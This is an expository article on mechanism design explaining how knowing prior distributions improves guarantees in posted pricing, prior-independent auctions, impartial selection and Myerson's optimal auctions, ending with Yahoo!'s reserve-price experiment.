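# Using prior distributions over inputs to improve mechanism guarantees: from Bayesian auctions and posted prices to impartial selection

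## Mechanisms, guarantees and prior distributions

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and theoretical computer science, studies how to choose rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a learned society that awards a prize to one of its own members does not know whom the members admire. In either case the organiser has to ask people who care about the result, so a bad rule can give them a reason to lie. The economist Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out his formulation, in which participants send messages and a rule chosen beforehand, called the mechanism, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

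The participants in a mechanism are called agents. In much of auction theory, an agent's private information is a single number, the agent's value, which is the most the agent would pay for the item. In a vote, it is the set of candidates the agent approves of. A guarantee is a bound on how far the mechanism's outcome can fall short of the best one. Designers who know nothing about the agents can often guarantee little. Knowing the prior, which is the probability distribution of the agents' private information, often allows a much stronger guarantee, though in some problems it does not help.

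### One buyer and a price

In the simplest sale, a seller offers one item at a price r to one buyer, who values it at v. The buyer buys if v is at least r, gaining v − r. Otherwise there is no sale and the seller earns nothing. The outcome is the same if the seller first asks for v and then sells at r whenever the reported value is at least r. The buyer cannot gain by misreporting, because the report affects only whether the sale happens, not the price. Overstating v could only lead the buyer to pay more than the item is worth to them, and understating it could only lose them a purchase worth making.

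A mechanism is truthful, or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible", if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many natural rules are not truthful. If a seller gave the item free to whoever reported the highest value, everyone would name the highest number they could think of (Hartline, 2013, *Mechanism Design and Approximation*). If the seller charged a lone buyer whatever the buyer reported, the buyer would report a penny. With one buyer, the truthful auctions are exactly the posted prices, including prices that the seller picks at random (Roughgarden, 2016, *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*), since if two reports both led to a sale but at different prices, every buyer would give the one with the lower price.

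The best price to post depends on the seller's aim. A seller who only wants the item to go to someone who values it should charge zero, whatever the buyer's value v. A similar result holds with many bidders. In the second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder again faces a price that depends only on the others' bids. No bidder can therefore do better than to bid their true value. When they all do so, the item goes to the bidder who values it most, and knowing the distribution could not improve on that.

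The price that maximizes revenue, however, is v itself, which the seller does not know. A price of 10 earns 10 from a buyer who would have paid 100 and nothing from a buyer who would have paid 9. No price is best for every value, so to compare prices the seller needs some way of weighing possible buyers against each other.

### The best price under a prior

The prior supplies the weights, and may come from records of past sales or general familiarity with the market. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) describes a concert organiser taking telephone bookings who doesn't know what a given caller would pay but knows how such preferences are distributed.

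If F(x) is the probability that the buyer's value is at most x, a price r sells with probability 1 − F(r), so its expected revenue is r(1 − F(r)). If the value is uniform on [0,1], meaning that every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then F(r) = r and the expected revenue is r(1 − r) = 1/4 − (r − 1/2)². The best price is therefore 1/2, with expected revenue 1/4. Picking the price at random does not help, because the expected revenue is then an average of numbers that are each at most 1/4. Since posted prices are the only truthful auctions for one buyer, no truthful mechanism earns more. Economists call the best price for a distribution its monopoly price.

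A seller needs to know the scale of the buyer's value to choose a sensible price. If values are uniform on [0,H], the same calculation gives a best price of H/2 and revenue of H/4. Suppose the seller does not know whether H is 1 or 1,000. A price of 500 earns 250 on average if H is 1,000, but nothing if H is 1. A price of 1/2 earns the best possible 1/4 if H is 1, but just under 1/2 if H is 1,000. Asking the buyer does not help, because a truthful mechanism cannot let the price depend on the answer.

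### Benchmarks, ratios and differences

Whether 1/4 is a good result depends on what it is compared with. In the uniform example, a seller who knew the buyer's value would collect 1/2 on average. A price of 1/2 collects half of that, which is the most any seller who doesn't know the value can collect. The quantity a result is compared with is called the benchmark. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes it as a target that the designer "would be ecstatic to achieve", on the working assumption that no available mechanism quite achieves it.

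Guarantees commonly compare a mechanism's result with the benchmark in one of two ways. A ratio guarantee bounds the result as a fraction of the benchmark. Many papers invert the fraction, so a "2-approximation" is a mechanism that always achieves at least half the benchmark. An additive guarantee bounds the difference between the benchmark and the result. For money, the ratio is usually more useful because, as Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen observe, it cancels out the units. How much a shortfall of 5 matters depends on whether the item is a sandwich or a house.

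Vote counts are different because a vote is a natural unit. *Impartial selection with prior information* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2021) studies impartial selection, in which a group picks one of its members by nomination and nobody's nominations may affect their own chance of winning. The paper measures the gap between the largest number of nominations anyone received and the number the winner received. If the most popular member has one nomination and the winner has none, the ratio between the two numbers is as bad as it can be, but the gap is only one nomination.

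The other choice behind a guarantee is the set of inputs it covers. It may hold for every input separately, or only on average under a prior. Even the price of 1/2 looks quite different depending on how one makes these choices. With the buyer's own value as the benchmark:

| Guarantee for a price of 1/2 | For every value in [0,1] | On average, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the value that the seller collects | 0 | 1/2 |
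| Shortfall from the value | at most 1/2 | 1/4 |

The zero comes from a buyer with value 0.49, who pays nothing. The shortfall is largest for a buyer just under 1/2, who does not buy, and for a buyer at 1, who would have paid twice as much. The additive measure is still useful to a seller who knows only the range of possible values. Bergemann and Schlag's *Pricing without Priors* shows that a seller who wants the smallest worst-case shortfall, or regret, should randomise over a range of prices whose lower end is above zero.

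### Three ways to design

*Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* (Hartline, Johnsen and Li, 2020) puts the main approaches into one notation. M(v) is the performance of mechanism M on input v, where v now lists all the agents' private information, and M(F) is its average performance when the input comes from distribution F.

In prior-based design, usually called Bayesian, the designer knows F and looks for the mechanism with the largest M(F). The uniform example is prior-based. We call the best mechanism OPT_F, with a subscript because different distributions generally have different best mechanisms.

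In prior-independent design, inputs are drawn from a distribution F that the designer does not know, so the designer must commit to a single mechanism M for a whole family of possible distributions. The mechanism's score is the largest value of OPT_F(F)/M(F) over the family, where both terms are averages under F. The designer wants this score to be as close to 1 as possible.

Prior-free design makes guarantees that don't depend on a distribution over inputs. The designer fixes a benchmark B and looks for a mechanism M that keeps the ratio B(v)/M(v) small on every input v.

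The phrase "worst case" can mislead because it has different meanings in prior-independent and prior-free work. In prior-independent design it refers to the worst distribution, and the mechanism may still do badly on some inputs, whereas in prior-free design it refers to the worst input.

Prior-independent design can help with the scale problem. Suppose the seller does not know H but has seen the value of one earlier buyer from the same market, and posts that value as the price. Hartline (2013) calculates in *Prior-independent Approximation* that when values are uniform on [0,1], this random price earns 1/6 on average, while the best price earns 1/4. On [0,H] both revenues are multiplied by H, so the seller gets two thirds of the best possible revenue whatever H is.

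A designer may lack the prior because the market is too small to estimate it. Hartline gives the example of spacecraft, which perhaps five organisations in the world would buy. Even a seller who interviewed them all would have only five data points, and the interviewees would also be the bidders. Earlier buyers may also hold back information about their values if they expect the seller to use it against them later. Large markets avoid these problems, but a posted price does well enough there that few sellers need a more sophisticated mechanism.

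Prior-free work has its own difficulty, since someone must choose the benchmark. Suppose four people would pay 12, 6, 4 and 3 for a film download that costs nothing to copy. The benchmark could be the sum of the values, 25, or the most that a single price could earn, which here is 12 (one sale at 12, two at 6, three at 4 or four at 3). If more buyers are added in the same pattern (12/5, 12/6 and so on), the sum keeps growing but the single-price revenue does not. Hartline and colleagues show that the sum of values is too loose to be very useful. A careful mechanism splits the buyers at random and charges each part the best price for the other, while a crude one picks a random power of two as the price. The careful mechanism may look no better than the crude one when measured against the sum of values, but the single-price benchmark distinguishes them.

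A benchmark can also be too low, in which case approximating it proves nothing. The usual safeguard requires that, for every distribution in some family, the benchmark's average is at least the average performance of the best mechanism for that distribution. A prior-free guarantee against such a benchmark is also a prior-independent guarantee for the family. Hartline and colleagues proved that, among benchmarks that pass this test, one that allows the tightest approximation can be built from the best prior-independent mechanism. If that mechanism's worst ratio is β, the benchmark is β times the mechanism's own performance. This benchmark passes the test, the mechanism approximates it within β on every input, and no other benchmark that passes allows a tighter approximation. They interpret this to mean that prior-free analysis against the best benchmark adds no robustness beyond that of prior-independent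 analysis.

### Independence between agents

When there are several agents, the prior is a joint distribution over their private information. The agents are independent if learning one agent's private information would not change the probabilities for the others. The probability of any combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. For example, if two bidders have independent values, each uniform on [0,1], both values exceed 1/2 with probability 1/4. If both bidders intend to resell the item in the same market, their values are probably correlated, in which case the product rule fails.

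Most of the theory assumes independence, though few people defend the assumption as realistic. Roughgarden says that one often makes it because it gives a helpful framework, not because one literally believes it. In selection by nomination, the guarantees depend heavily on it. If 400 voters each nominate a certain candidate independently with probability 1/2, the candidate's total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, so the prior predicts the actual count well. If the 400 are a bloc that nominates the candidate all together or not at all, each with probability 1/2, the mean is still 200 but the actual count is always 0 or 400. Caragiannis and colleagues use two such blocs to construct an example where even their preferred mechanism falls short by an amount proportional to the size of the group. They require independence only between voters, and in the more general of their models,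 one voter's nominations of different candidates may be correlated.

### Priors for performance and priors for incentives

In the mechanisms discussed so far, the prior affects performance but not incentives. Suppose a seller believes that values are uniform on [0,1] and posts a price of 1/2, when values are actually uniform on [0,2]. The seller earns 3/8 on average, instead of the 1/2 that a price of 1 would have earned, but the buyer still has no reason to lie. Roughgarden remarks that bidders in a truthful auction need not know or care about the distribution. Similarly, in impartial mechanisms with a prior, nobody's nominations affect their own chance of winning, whatever the nominations are, so a bad prior can only lead to a less popular winner. Caragiannis and colleagues suspect that their strongest bound needs a highly accurate prior.

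In other mechanisms, the incentives depend on the prior. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so everyone has reason to bid below their value, and how far below depends on the competition. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1], the equilibrium is to bid half one's value. If the rival does this, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability 2b, and the expected gain (v − b)·2b is largest at b = v/2. If high values are more common, for example if a value falls below x with probability x², the equilibrium bid rises to two thirds of the value. Hartline ran a two-bidder auction with 21 students, using real money, and told them the exact distribution. They still tended to bid more than the equilibrium half, though a few of them knew the theory beforehand.

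An auctioneer could ask bidders for their values and do the halving for them, so that the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. Under the uniform prior, each bidder then does best by being honest as long as the other is honest. This is a small case of the revelation principle, which states that any equilibrium of any mechanism has an equivalent in which agents report their private information truthfully. The honesty here is of a weaker kind, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, which means that telling the truth is best on average, given the prior and given that the others tell the truth. If the prior changes to the one with more high values and the auctioneer keeps the halving, a bidder with value 0.6 does best by reporting 0.8. Here a wrong prior gives bidders a reason to misreport, in addition to reducing the mechanism's quality.

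Designers accept this weakness because the weaker condition is easier to satisfy. Suppose three neighbours value a footbridge at 50, 40 and 20, and it costs 90. In the truthful mechanism due to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, the bridge is built if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each neighbour pays the cost minus what the other two reported. The payments are 30, 20 and 0. Each neighbour gains 20, which is the bridge's total benefit minus its cost, so nobody can do better by changing the decision with a false report. But the payments total only 50, which doesn't cover the cost of the bridge.

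Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance if honest reporting only has to be each person's best choice on average. Each person's payment then reflects the average effect of their report on the others, which the designer computes from the prior, rather than its effect given the others' actual reports. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some people would also rather stay out once they know their own value, so the scheme works only where participation is compulsory.

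## What knowing the distribution can and cannot add

A designer who insists on a truthful mechanism can use a prior only to choose the mechanism. How much the prior helps depends on how well the designer could do without it. A designer with no prior can still choose a mechanism at random, which sometimes guarantees more than any fixed mechanism.

*Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (2019) gives an example in which a seller posts a price to a buyer whose value follows one of two distributions, A or B, and the seller does not know which. The value is always 1 under A, and is 0 or 2 with equal probability under B. A price of 1 earns 1 under A and 1/2 on average under B, while a price of 2 earns nothing under A and 1 on average under B. The best guarantee from a single price is therefore 1/2. But a seller who charges 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability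 1/3 earns 2/3 on average under either distribution.

### Trading coin flips for a prior

A seller who knew which distribution applied would not need the coin. This holds quite generally, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a designer runs one of the deterministic mechanisms M₁, …, Mₖ, choosing Mᵢ with probability qᵢ before seeing any reports. Let L(M, v) be the loss of mechanism M on input v, for example the shortfall from the benchmark. Suppose the lottery's expected loss is at most α on every input:

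q₁L(M₁, v) + … + qₖL(Mₖ, v) ≤ α for every v.

Now let the inputs follow a known prior F. Averaging over F gives

q₁L(M₁, F) + … + qₖL(Mₖ, F) ≤ α,

where L(Mᵢ, F) is the average loss of Mᵢ under F. The left side is a weighted average of k numbers. If all of them exceeded α, their average would too, so at least one mechanism in the lottery has an average loss of at most α. A designer who knows F can compute the k numbers and run the mechanism with the smallest.

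The single mechanism's guarantee is weaker than the lottery's in one respect. It holds only on average over inputs, whereas the lottery's holds for every input, averaged over the coin flips. The single mechanism may therefore do badly on some inputs, and its guarantee depends on the prior being right.

The argument matters most where deterministic mechanisms do badly without a prior. *Competitive Auctions*, by Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, studies sales of goods in unlimited supply, such as digital files. It presents randomised truthful auctions that earn at least a constant fraction of the best single-price revenue on every input, and proves that no deterministic truthful auction does so. Given a prior, at least one of the deterministic auctions that a randomised auction draws from earns that fraction on average. In impartial selection, Caragiannis and colleagues knew of randomised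 mechanisms whose expected gap grows more slowly than the size of the group, but of no deterministic mechanism that improves on the worst possible gap. Given a prior, some deterministic mechanism also has an expected gap that grows more slowly than the group. The proof doesn't require voters to be independent, so a designer can replace a randomly drawn jury with a fixed one even when votes are correlated.

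Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, used the same reasoning for two bidders whose values may be correlated. They computed the best randomised auction for a known prior and then rewrote it as a lottery over deterministic truthful auctions. The lottery's average was already the best possible, so no auction in it could do better. Every one therefore had to be optimal, and the seller could run any of them.

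### The hardest prior

So a designer who knows the prior never does worse than the best lottery, and does better for some priors but not for others.

To see why, treat the problem as a game. The designer picks a mechanism, an opponent picks an input, and the designer pays the loss. A lottery over mechanisms is a random strategy for the designer, and a prior is a random strategy for the opponent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite game of this kind, neither side loses anything by having to reveal its random strategy first. Here that means

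min over lotteries of (max over inputs of expected loss) = max over priors F of (min over mechanisms M of L(M, F)).

The left side is the best guarantee without a prior. The right side is the best the designer can achieve when the opponent picks the worst prior and announces it. Computer scientists call this equality Yao's principle, after Andrew Yao, who applied it to algorithms in 1977.

In the example with A and B, the opponent's best strategy is to choose A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The buyer's value is then 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. A price of 1 sells with probability 2/3 and a price of 2 sells with probability 1/3, so both earn 2/3 in expectation, and no other price earns more. Even a seller who knows this distribution exactly can therefore expect at most 2/3, which the random price guarantees without that knowledge.

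Researchers mostly use the principle to prove impossibility results. If every deterministic mechanism does badly under the same prior, then no lottery over those mechanisms can do well on every input. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a problem in which a designer divides a set of tasks among n machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each machine has a self-interested owner, and only the owner knows how long the machine needs for each task.

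In one construction, a machine chosen at random takes a moderate time c, below 1/2, on each of n − 1 tasks. Every other machine could do one of those tasks in about one unit of time, so sharing them out would finish everything by time 1. But truthfulness limits how sharply the allocation can react to one machine owner's report, and on average the chosen machine keeps a constant fraction of the tasks. A truthful mechanism's average finishing time is then more than (n − 1)/12 times the optimum, so knowing this distribution does not stop the loss from growing with n. Without any prior, a randomised mechanism guarantees a finishing time of at most about n/2 times the optimum.

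### A buyer whose value lies between 1 and H

For a seller with one buyer, we can compute both sides of the equality by hand. The buyer's value v is in [1, H], the seller knows H, and the benchmark is v. *Optimal Platform Design* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2014) solves this problem as a warm-up for auctions with several bidders.

A fixed price above 1 earns nothing from a buyer with value 1. A price of 1 always sells, but it collects only 1 from a buyer with value H. So a fixed price can guarantee no more than 1/H of the buyer's value.

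The best random price is 1 with probability 1/(1 + ln H), and above 1 it has density 1/((1 + ln H)p). The density integrates to ln H/(1 + ln H), so the probabilities add up to 1. High prices are rarer in exact proportion to their size, which means that each small interval of prices contributes as much revenue as any other interval of the same length, provided the buyer accepts. A buyer with value v accepts every price up to v, so the expected revenue is

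1/(1 + ln H) + ∫₁ᵛ p · 1/((1 + ln H)p) dp = (1 + (v − 1))/(1 + ln H) = v/(1 + ln H).

The seller collects the fraction 1/(1 + ln H) from every possible buyer.

No other random price guarantees more, and a single prior proves it. Let Pr[v ≥ p] = 1/p for every p from 1 to H, so the value is exactly H with probability 1/H. Any price p in this range earns p · 1/p = 1, so economists call this the equal-revenue distribution. Prices outside the range earn less, and a random price's revenue is an average over fixed prices, so it is also at most 1. The mean value is the area under Pr[v ≥ p], which is 1 from p = 0 to 1 and ∫₁ᴴ (1/p) dp = ln H from 1 to H, for a total of 1 + ln H. A random price that collected at least a fraction c of every value would earn at least c(1 + ln H) on average under this prior. Since it earns at most 1, c is at most 1/(1 + ln H).

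For H = 100 the figures are:

| What the seller has | A best choice of price | Fraction of the value collected |
|---|---|---|
| No prior, no randomness | 1 | 0.01 for the worst buyer |
| No prior, a random price | The distribution above | 0.18 for every buyer |
| Equal-revenue prior | Anything from 1 to 100 | 0.18 on average |
| Uniform prior on [1, 100] | 50 | 0.50 on average |

Under the uniform prior, a price of 50 earns about 25.3 in expectation, while the mean value is 50.5. The gap between the guarantees of fixed and random prices widens with H. At H = 1,000,000, a fixed price guarantees a millionth of the value, while the random price guarantees nearly 7 per cent.

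The same method works when the seller cares about the shortfall instead of the fraction, but it gives a different price. With H = 100, the best fixed price is 50, which can fall short by 50. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) presents the best random price, due to Bergemann and Schlag. It has density 1/p between H/e and H, here between about 37 and 100, and never falls short by more than H/e, or 36.8. The hardest prior is an equal-revenue distribution that starts at H/e instead of 1. Every price in the range earns H/e and the mean value is 2H/e, so even a seller who knows this prior falls short by 36.8. But this random price earns nothing from buyers with values below 37, so the fraction it guarantees is zero, and the price designed for the fraction can fall short by 82.

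### Three ways a prior helps

If a designer would otherwise have to randomise, knowing the prior always removes that need, but this is the only benefit it always brings. In the example, knowing the prior raises a deterministic seller's guarantee from 0.01 to at least 0.18, and under the equal-revenue prior the seller gets no more than 0.18.

The rise from 0.18 to 0.50 instead occurs because a uniform prior is not one of the hard ones. Designers can count on such a gain only if they have some reason to rule out the hard priors. With several agents, they usually do so by assuming independence. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform on [0, 1] in a slow market and uniform on [0, 1000] in a boom, and each kind of market is equally likely. If nobody knows the state of the market, the values are correlated, because a value of 600 occurs only in a boom, when the rival's value is also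 likely to be high. Mixing independent priors thus usually produces a prior that is not independent, as *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (Hartline and Johnsen, 2021) points out for bidders with identical distributions. An opponent who may announce only independent priors cannot announce such mixtures, and those may be the hardest. According to *Scale-robust Auctions* (2025), all mechanisms perform poorly without some restriction of this kind, so the analysis does not distinguish good ones from bad.

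A prior also permits a fairer benchmark, the highest average revenue that any mechanism can earn under that prior. This is the usual benchmark for revenue in auctions. Under the equal-revenue prior with H = 100, it equals 1, and the seller earns all of it, although this is only 18 per cent of the buyer's expected value. The seller misses the other 82 per cent because the buyer's value is unknown, and no choice of price could recover it.

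For a designer who does not know the prior, the fairer benchmark helps only if the family of priors is also restricted. Hartline and Johnsen show this by generating the same mix of buyers in two ways. In the first, the prior is the equal-revenue distribution, and the best revenue is 1. In the second, an opponent draws a number v from the equal-revenue distribution and makes the prior "the value is certainly v". A seller who knew that prior would charge v, so the benchmark is 1 + ln H on average. A seller who does not know the prior cannot tell the two cases apart and earns at most 1 on average in either. If every distribution is allowed, a prior-independent mechanism can therefore guarantee no more than a 1/(1 + ln H) fraction of the benchmark, the same as with no prior at all. Hartline and Johnsen call such pairs "dual blends" and use them to prove limits for auctions with two bidders.

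### What the argument requires

The proof treated the loss of a lottery as the weighted average of its members' losses. This is true of expected revenue and expected shortfall. It is also true of revenue divided by the benchmark, because the benchmark on a given input is the same for every member. It is not true of the benchmark divided by revenue. For a buyer with value 2, the random price in the example sometimes earns nothing, so the average of 2/revenue is infinite, although 2 divided by the average revenue is only 1 + ln H. When the goal is to minimize a quantity, such as a finishing time, the ratio is that quantity divided by the benchmark, so averaging is valid.

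Averaging the fraction over buyers also gives a different result from dividing average revenue by average value. Under the equal-revenue prior with H = 100, a price of 1 collects 0.18 of the average value, but the average fraction is about 0.50, because most buyers have low values and pay a large share of them. Hartline gives a different prior that is hardest for the average fraction, with density 1/((1 + ln H)v) below H and probability 1/(1 + ln H) at H itself. With H = 100, 18 per cent of buyers have the top value, and every price collects an average fraction of 0.18. The choice of measure also matters outside pricing. In *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio*, Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues (2022) study rules that accept or reject offers as they arrive, and note that a rule can do well against the average optimum but poorly against the optimum that actually occurs.

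The equality also needs a finite game or some substitute for one. The pricing example has infinitely many prices, but the calculation confirms the equality directly. Anastasiadis and colleagues use hard instances that grow with the worst-case ratio of the mechanisms in the lottery, so they first treat lotteries over finitely many mechanisms, whose ratios have a common bound. To extend the result to infinite lists, they drop the least likely mechanisms and show that this hardly changes the guarantee.

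The other condition is that each mechanism in the lottery must itself be truthful. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) distinguishes universally truthful mechanisms, which are lotteries over truthful deterministic mechanisms, from mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, where honesty is best on average over the coin flips. Suppose a seller offers item X for 10, item Y for 10, or a coin flip between the two for 6. A buyer who wants only one item and values X at 13 and Y at 8 gains 3 by buying X and 4.5 on average by taking the coin flip. But if the buyer knew the coin would give Y, taking it would gain only 2, so the buyer would choose X instead. Fixing the coin in advance changes what buyers choose, so the averages in the proof no longer describe the mechanism the seller runs.

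Randomness can still increase revenue in such cases, even when the seller knows the prior. Dobzinski and colleagues constructed a correlated prior for three bidders, each with four possible values, under which the best auction that is truthful in expectation earns more than any deterministic one. They also proved that, with a single item, some deterministic auction always earns at least 3/5 as much. No such guarantee holds with several items. *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (2009) shows that a seller who knows the prior can earn arbitrarily many times as much by offering lotteries over items as by pricing the items separately. For a single item and bidders with independent values, Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that the best auction is deterministic, even if the seller may use mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation.

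## Optimal auctions: virtual values and reserve prices

Myerson's proof that the best single-item auction needs no randomization also identifies that auction. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) considered a seller with one item and several bidders with independent values, and assumed that the seller knows each value's distribution. By the revelation principle, the seller loses nothing by considering only auctions in which bidders report their values. Reporting honestly must then be each bidder's best choice on average, and no bidder may expect to lose by taking part.

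### From honest reports to virtual values

For one bidder with value v, let x(v) be the chance of winning and p(v) the expected payment, both averaged over the other bidders' values. The bidder's expected gain is u(v) = v·x(v) − p(v). A bidder who reports w instead gains v·x(w) − p(w), which equals u(w) + (v − w)x(w). So honesty requires u(v) ≥ u(w) + (v − w)x(w). It also requires the same inequality with v and w swapped, since a bidder with value w must not want to report v. Together, for v > w, the two inequalities give

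(v − w)x(w) ≤ u(v) − u(w) ≤ (v − w)x(v).

The outer terms show that x(w) ≤ x(v), so a higher report can never reduce the chance of winning. Dividing by v − w and letting w approach v shows that u grows at the rate x(v). If the lowest possible value is 0, then

u(v) = u(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds,

p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds − u(0).

The rule for who wins therefore determines the expected payments, apart from u(0), the gain of a bidder with value 0. A negative u(0) would keep that bidder away, and the seller has no reason to make it positive, so it is 0. Two auctions that pick the same winners therefore earn the same on average, a result known as revenue equivalence. For example, with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], both the first-price and the second-price auction give the item to the bidder with the higher value. The winner pays half of the higher value, which averages 2/3, in the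 first-price auction and the lower value, which averages 1/3, in the second-price auction, so both auctions earn 1/3 on average.

The seller's expected revenue from the bidder is the average of p(v) under the prior, whose density is f. In the double integral this produces, each x(s) counts once for every value above s, and those values have total probability 1 − F(s). The average payment is therefore

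∫ x(v) · [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] · f(v) dv.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value, φ(v). Summing over the bidders shows that the seller's expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, counted as 0 when nobody wins.

Suppose there is one buyer and the seller cuts the price from r to r − d, for a tiny d. The probability of a sale rises by f(r)d, and each extra sale brings in about r. But the seller also collects d less when the buyer's value is above r, which has probability 1 − F(r). The net gain is f(r)d·φ(r). The virtual value φ(r) is thus what the seller gains by serving a buyer with value r, after the correction subtracts the discount this gives to buyers with higher values. Under the uniform prior on [0,1], φ(v) = 2v − 1, so serving a buyer with value 0.4 costs the seller 0.2.

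To maximize revenue, the seller should give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep it if every virtual value is negative. This rule is compatible with honesty if the distribution is regular, meaning that φ(v) rises with v, because a higher report then never hurts a bidder's chances. The winner pays the lowest report that would still have won, which makes the auction truthful, although Myerson required honesty to be best only on average. As with a posted price, a wrong prior costs the seller revenue but gives bidders no reason to lie or to stay away.

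### Two bidders and a reserve price

If all bidders' values have the same regular distribution, the highest bidder has the highest virtual value. The best auction is then a second-price auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item. The reserve is the value at which φ is zero, which is the monopoly price for a single buyer. For values uniform on [0,1], the reserve is 1/2 regardless of the number of bidders.

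With two such bidders, the second-price auction earns 1/3 without a reserve and 5/12 with a reserve of 1/2:

| Values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All cases | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

Averaged over all outcomes, the seller loses 1/24 from cases where both values are below 1/2 and the item goes unsold, and gains 1/8 from cases where the reserve replaces a lower second bid. When both values are above 1/2, the reserve changes nothing. The reserve lowers the bidders' combined average gain from 1/3 to 1/6. Half of that loss goes to the seller, and the other half is lost to everyone because the item sometimes goes unsold and the seller has no use for it.

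Integrating virtual values gives the same revenues. The higher of the two values has density 2v and virtual value 2v − 1, so expected revenue is the integral of (2v − 1)·2v, which is 1/3 from 0 to 1 (no reserve) and 5/12 from 1/2 to 1 (a reserve of 1/2). The reserve removes exactly the sales whose virtual value is negative. Adding a third bidder instead of the reserve would raise revenue more, to 1/2.

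### When the highest bidder loses

Suppose instead that Ann's value is uniform on [0,1] and Ben's on [0,2]. Their virtual values are 2a − 1 and 2b − 2. If Ann's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Ann wins, although Ben values the item more. She pays 0.7, the lowest value she could have reported and still won. Ben would have needed a value above 1.3 to win. The seller handicaps Ben because his value is often high, and the risk of losing to Ann discourages him from understating it.

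The handicap raises the seller's revenue considerably. For this pair, a second-price auction earns about 0.42 on average, the same auction with the best single reserve, 3/4, earns about 0.56, and the optimal auction earns about 0.65. *Tight Revenue Gaps among Simple Mechanisms* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with regular distributions in which the optimal auction earns 2.15 times as much as the best second-price auction with one reserve for all bidders. Earlier work had shown that this ratio is never above e, about 2.72. The paper also notes that treating bidders differently may seem unfair and that some markets do not allow it.

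When a distribution is not regular, the rule must be modified. Suppose a bidder's value is uniform on [0,3] with probability 3/4 and uniform on [3,8] with probability 1/4. The virtual value is 2v − 4 below 3 and 2v − 8 above it, so a bidder with value 2.9 has a virtual value of 1.8 and a bidder with value 4 has 0. If the highest virtual value won, the bidder with value 4 would do better to report 2.9. Myerson's solution, known as ironing, gives every value in a range the same priority. Here every value between about 2.4 and 4.4 gets a virtual value of 0.76, and any fixed rule can break ties.

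Ironed virtual values come from a graph of the seller's revenue from one buyer against the probability of sale. The slope of this curve is the virtual value, and a distribution is regular when the curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) defines the ironed curve as the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the original. Where the two curves differ, the ironed curve is a straight line, and its slope is the virtual value shared by all buyer values in that range.

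### Reserve prices at Yahoo!

In an auction of one item, a reserve price matters little once there are many bidders. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, calculate that with six bidders and values uniform on [0, 1], the best reserve adds less than a third of one per cent to revenue. Reserves matter more in search advertising because the search engine sells several positions on the page at once. Suppose the top position brings one click and the second 0.7, and there are two advertisers. Without a reserve, both are sure of 0.7 clicks and compete only for the remaining 0.3, so the search engine earns 0.1 on average. A reserve of 1/2 per click raises this to 0.475.

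In 2008, Yahoo! sold these positions in a generalized second-price auction, in which an advertiser pays the next-highest bid for each click. All keywords had a reserve of 10 cents, which the company had reached by trial and error since 1998. Ostrovsky and Schwarz showed that, if the advertisers' values are independent and follow the same regular distribution, the best reserve is again the value at which φ is zero.

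Yahoo! first had to estimate the distributions of advertisers' values. Advertisers in this kind of auction generally bid less than their values, so the company could not use the bids directly. For each of 461,648 keywords, it recorded the average number of advertisers and the average and spread of the bids over several weeks, leaving out the highest bid because the theory does not determine it. It then assumed that values follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value has a bell curve, and simulated equilibrium bids for many combinations of mean, spread and number of potential bidders. It used the combination that best matched each keyword's records to estimate the distribution and calculate the reserve. The median reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth of the reserves were 72 cents or more.

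Yahoo! randomly assigned 438,632 keywords to new reserves and kept 23,016 at 10 cents as a control group. It cautiously set most of the new reserves 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way from 10 cents to the estimated optimum. In a simulation of a typical keyword with six bidders and an optimal reserve of 37 cents, the old reserve earned 86 per cent of the best possible revenue and a reserve halfway to the optimum earned 96 per cent. A reserve that is too high could lose more revenue than one that is too low, which may be one reason sellers tend to set reserves below the theoretical optimum. Yahoo! also adjusted each advertiser's reserve for the quality of the advertisement, which departs from the theory.

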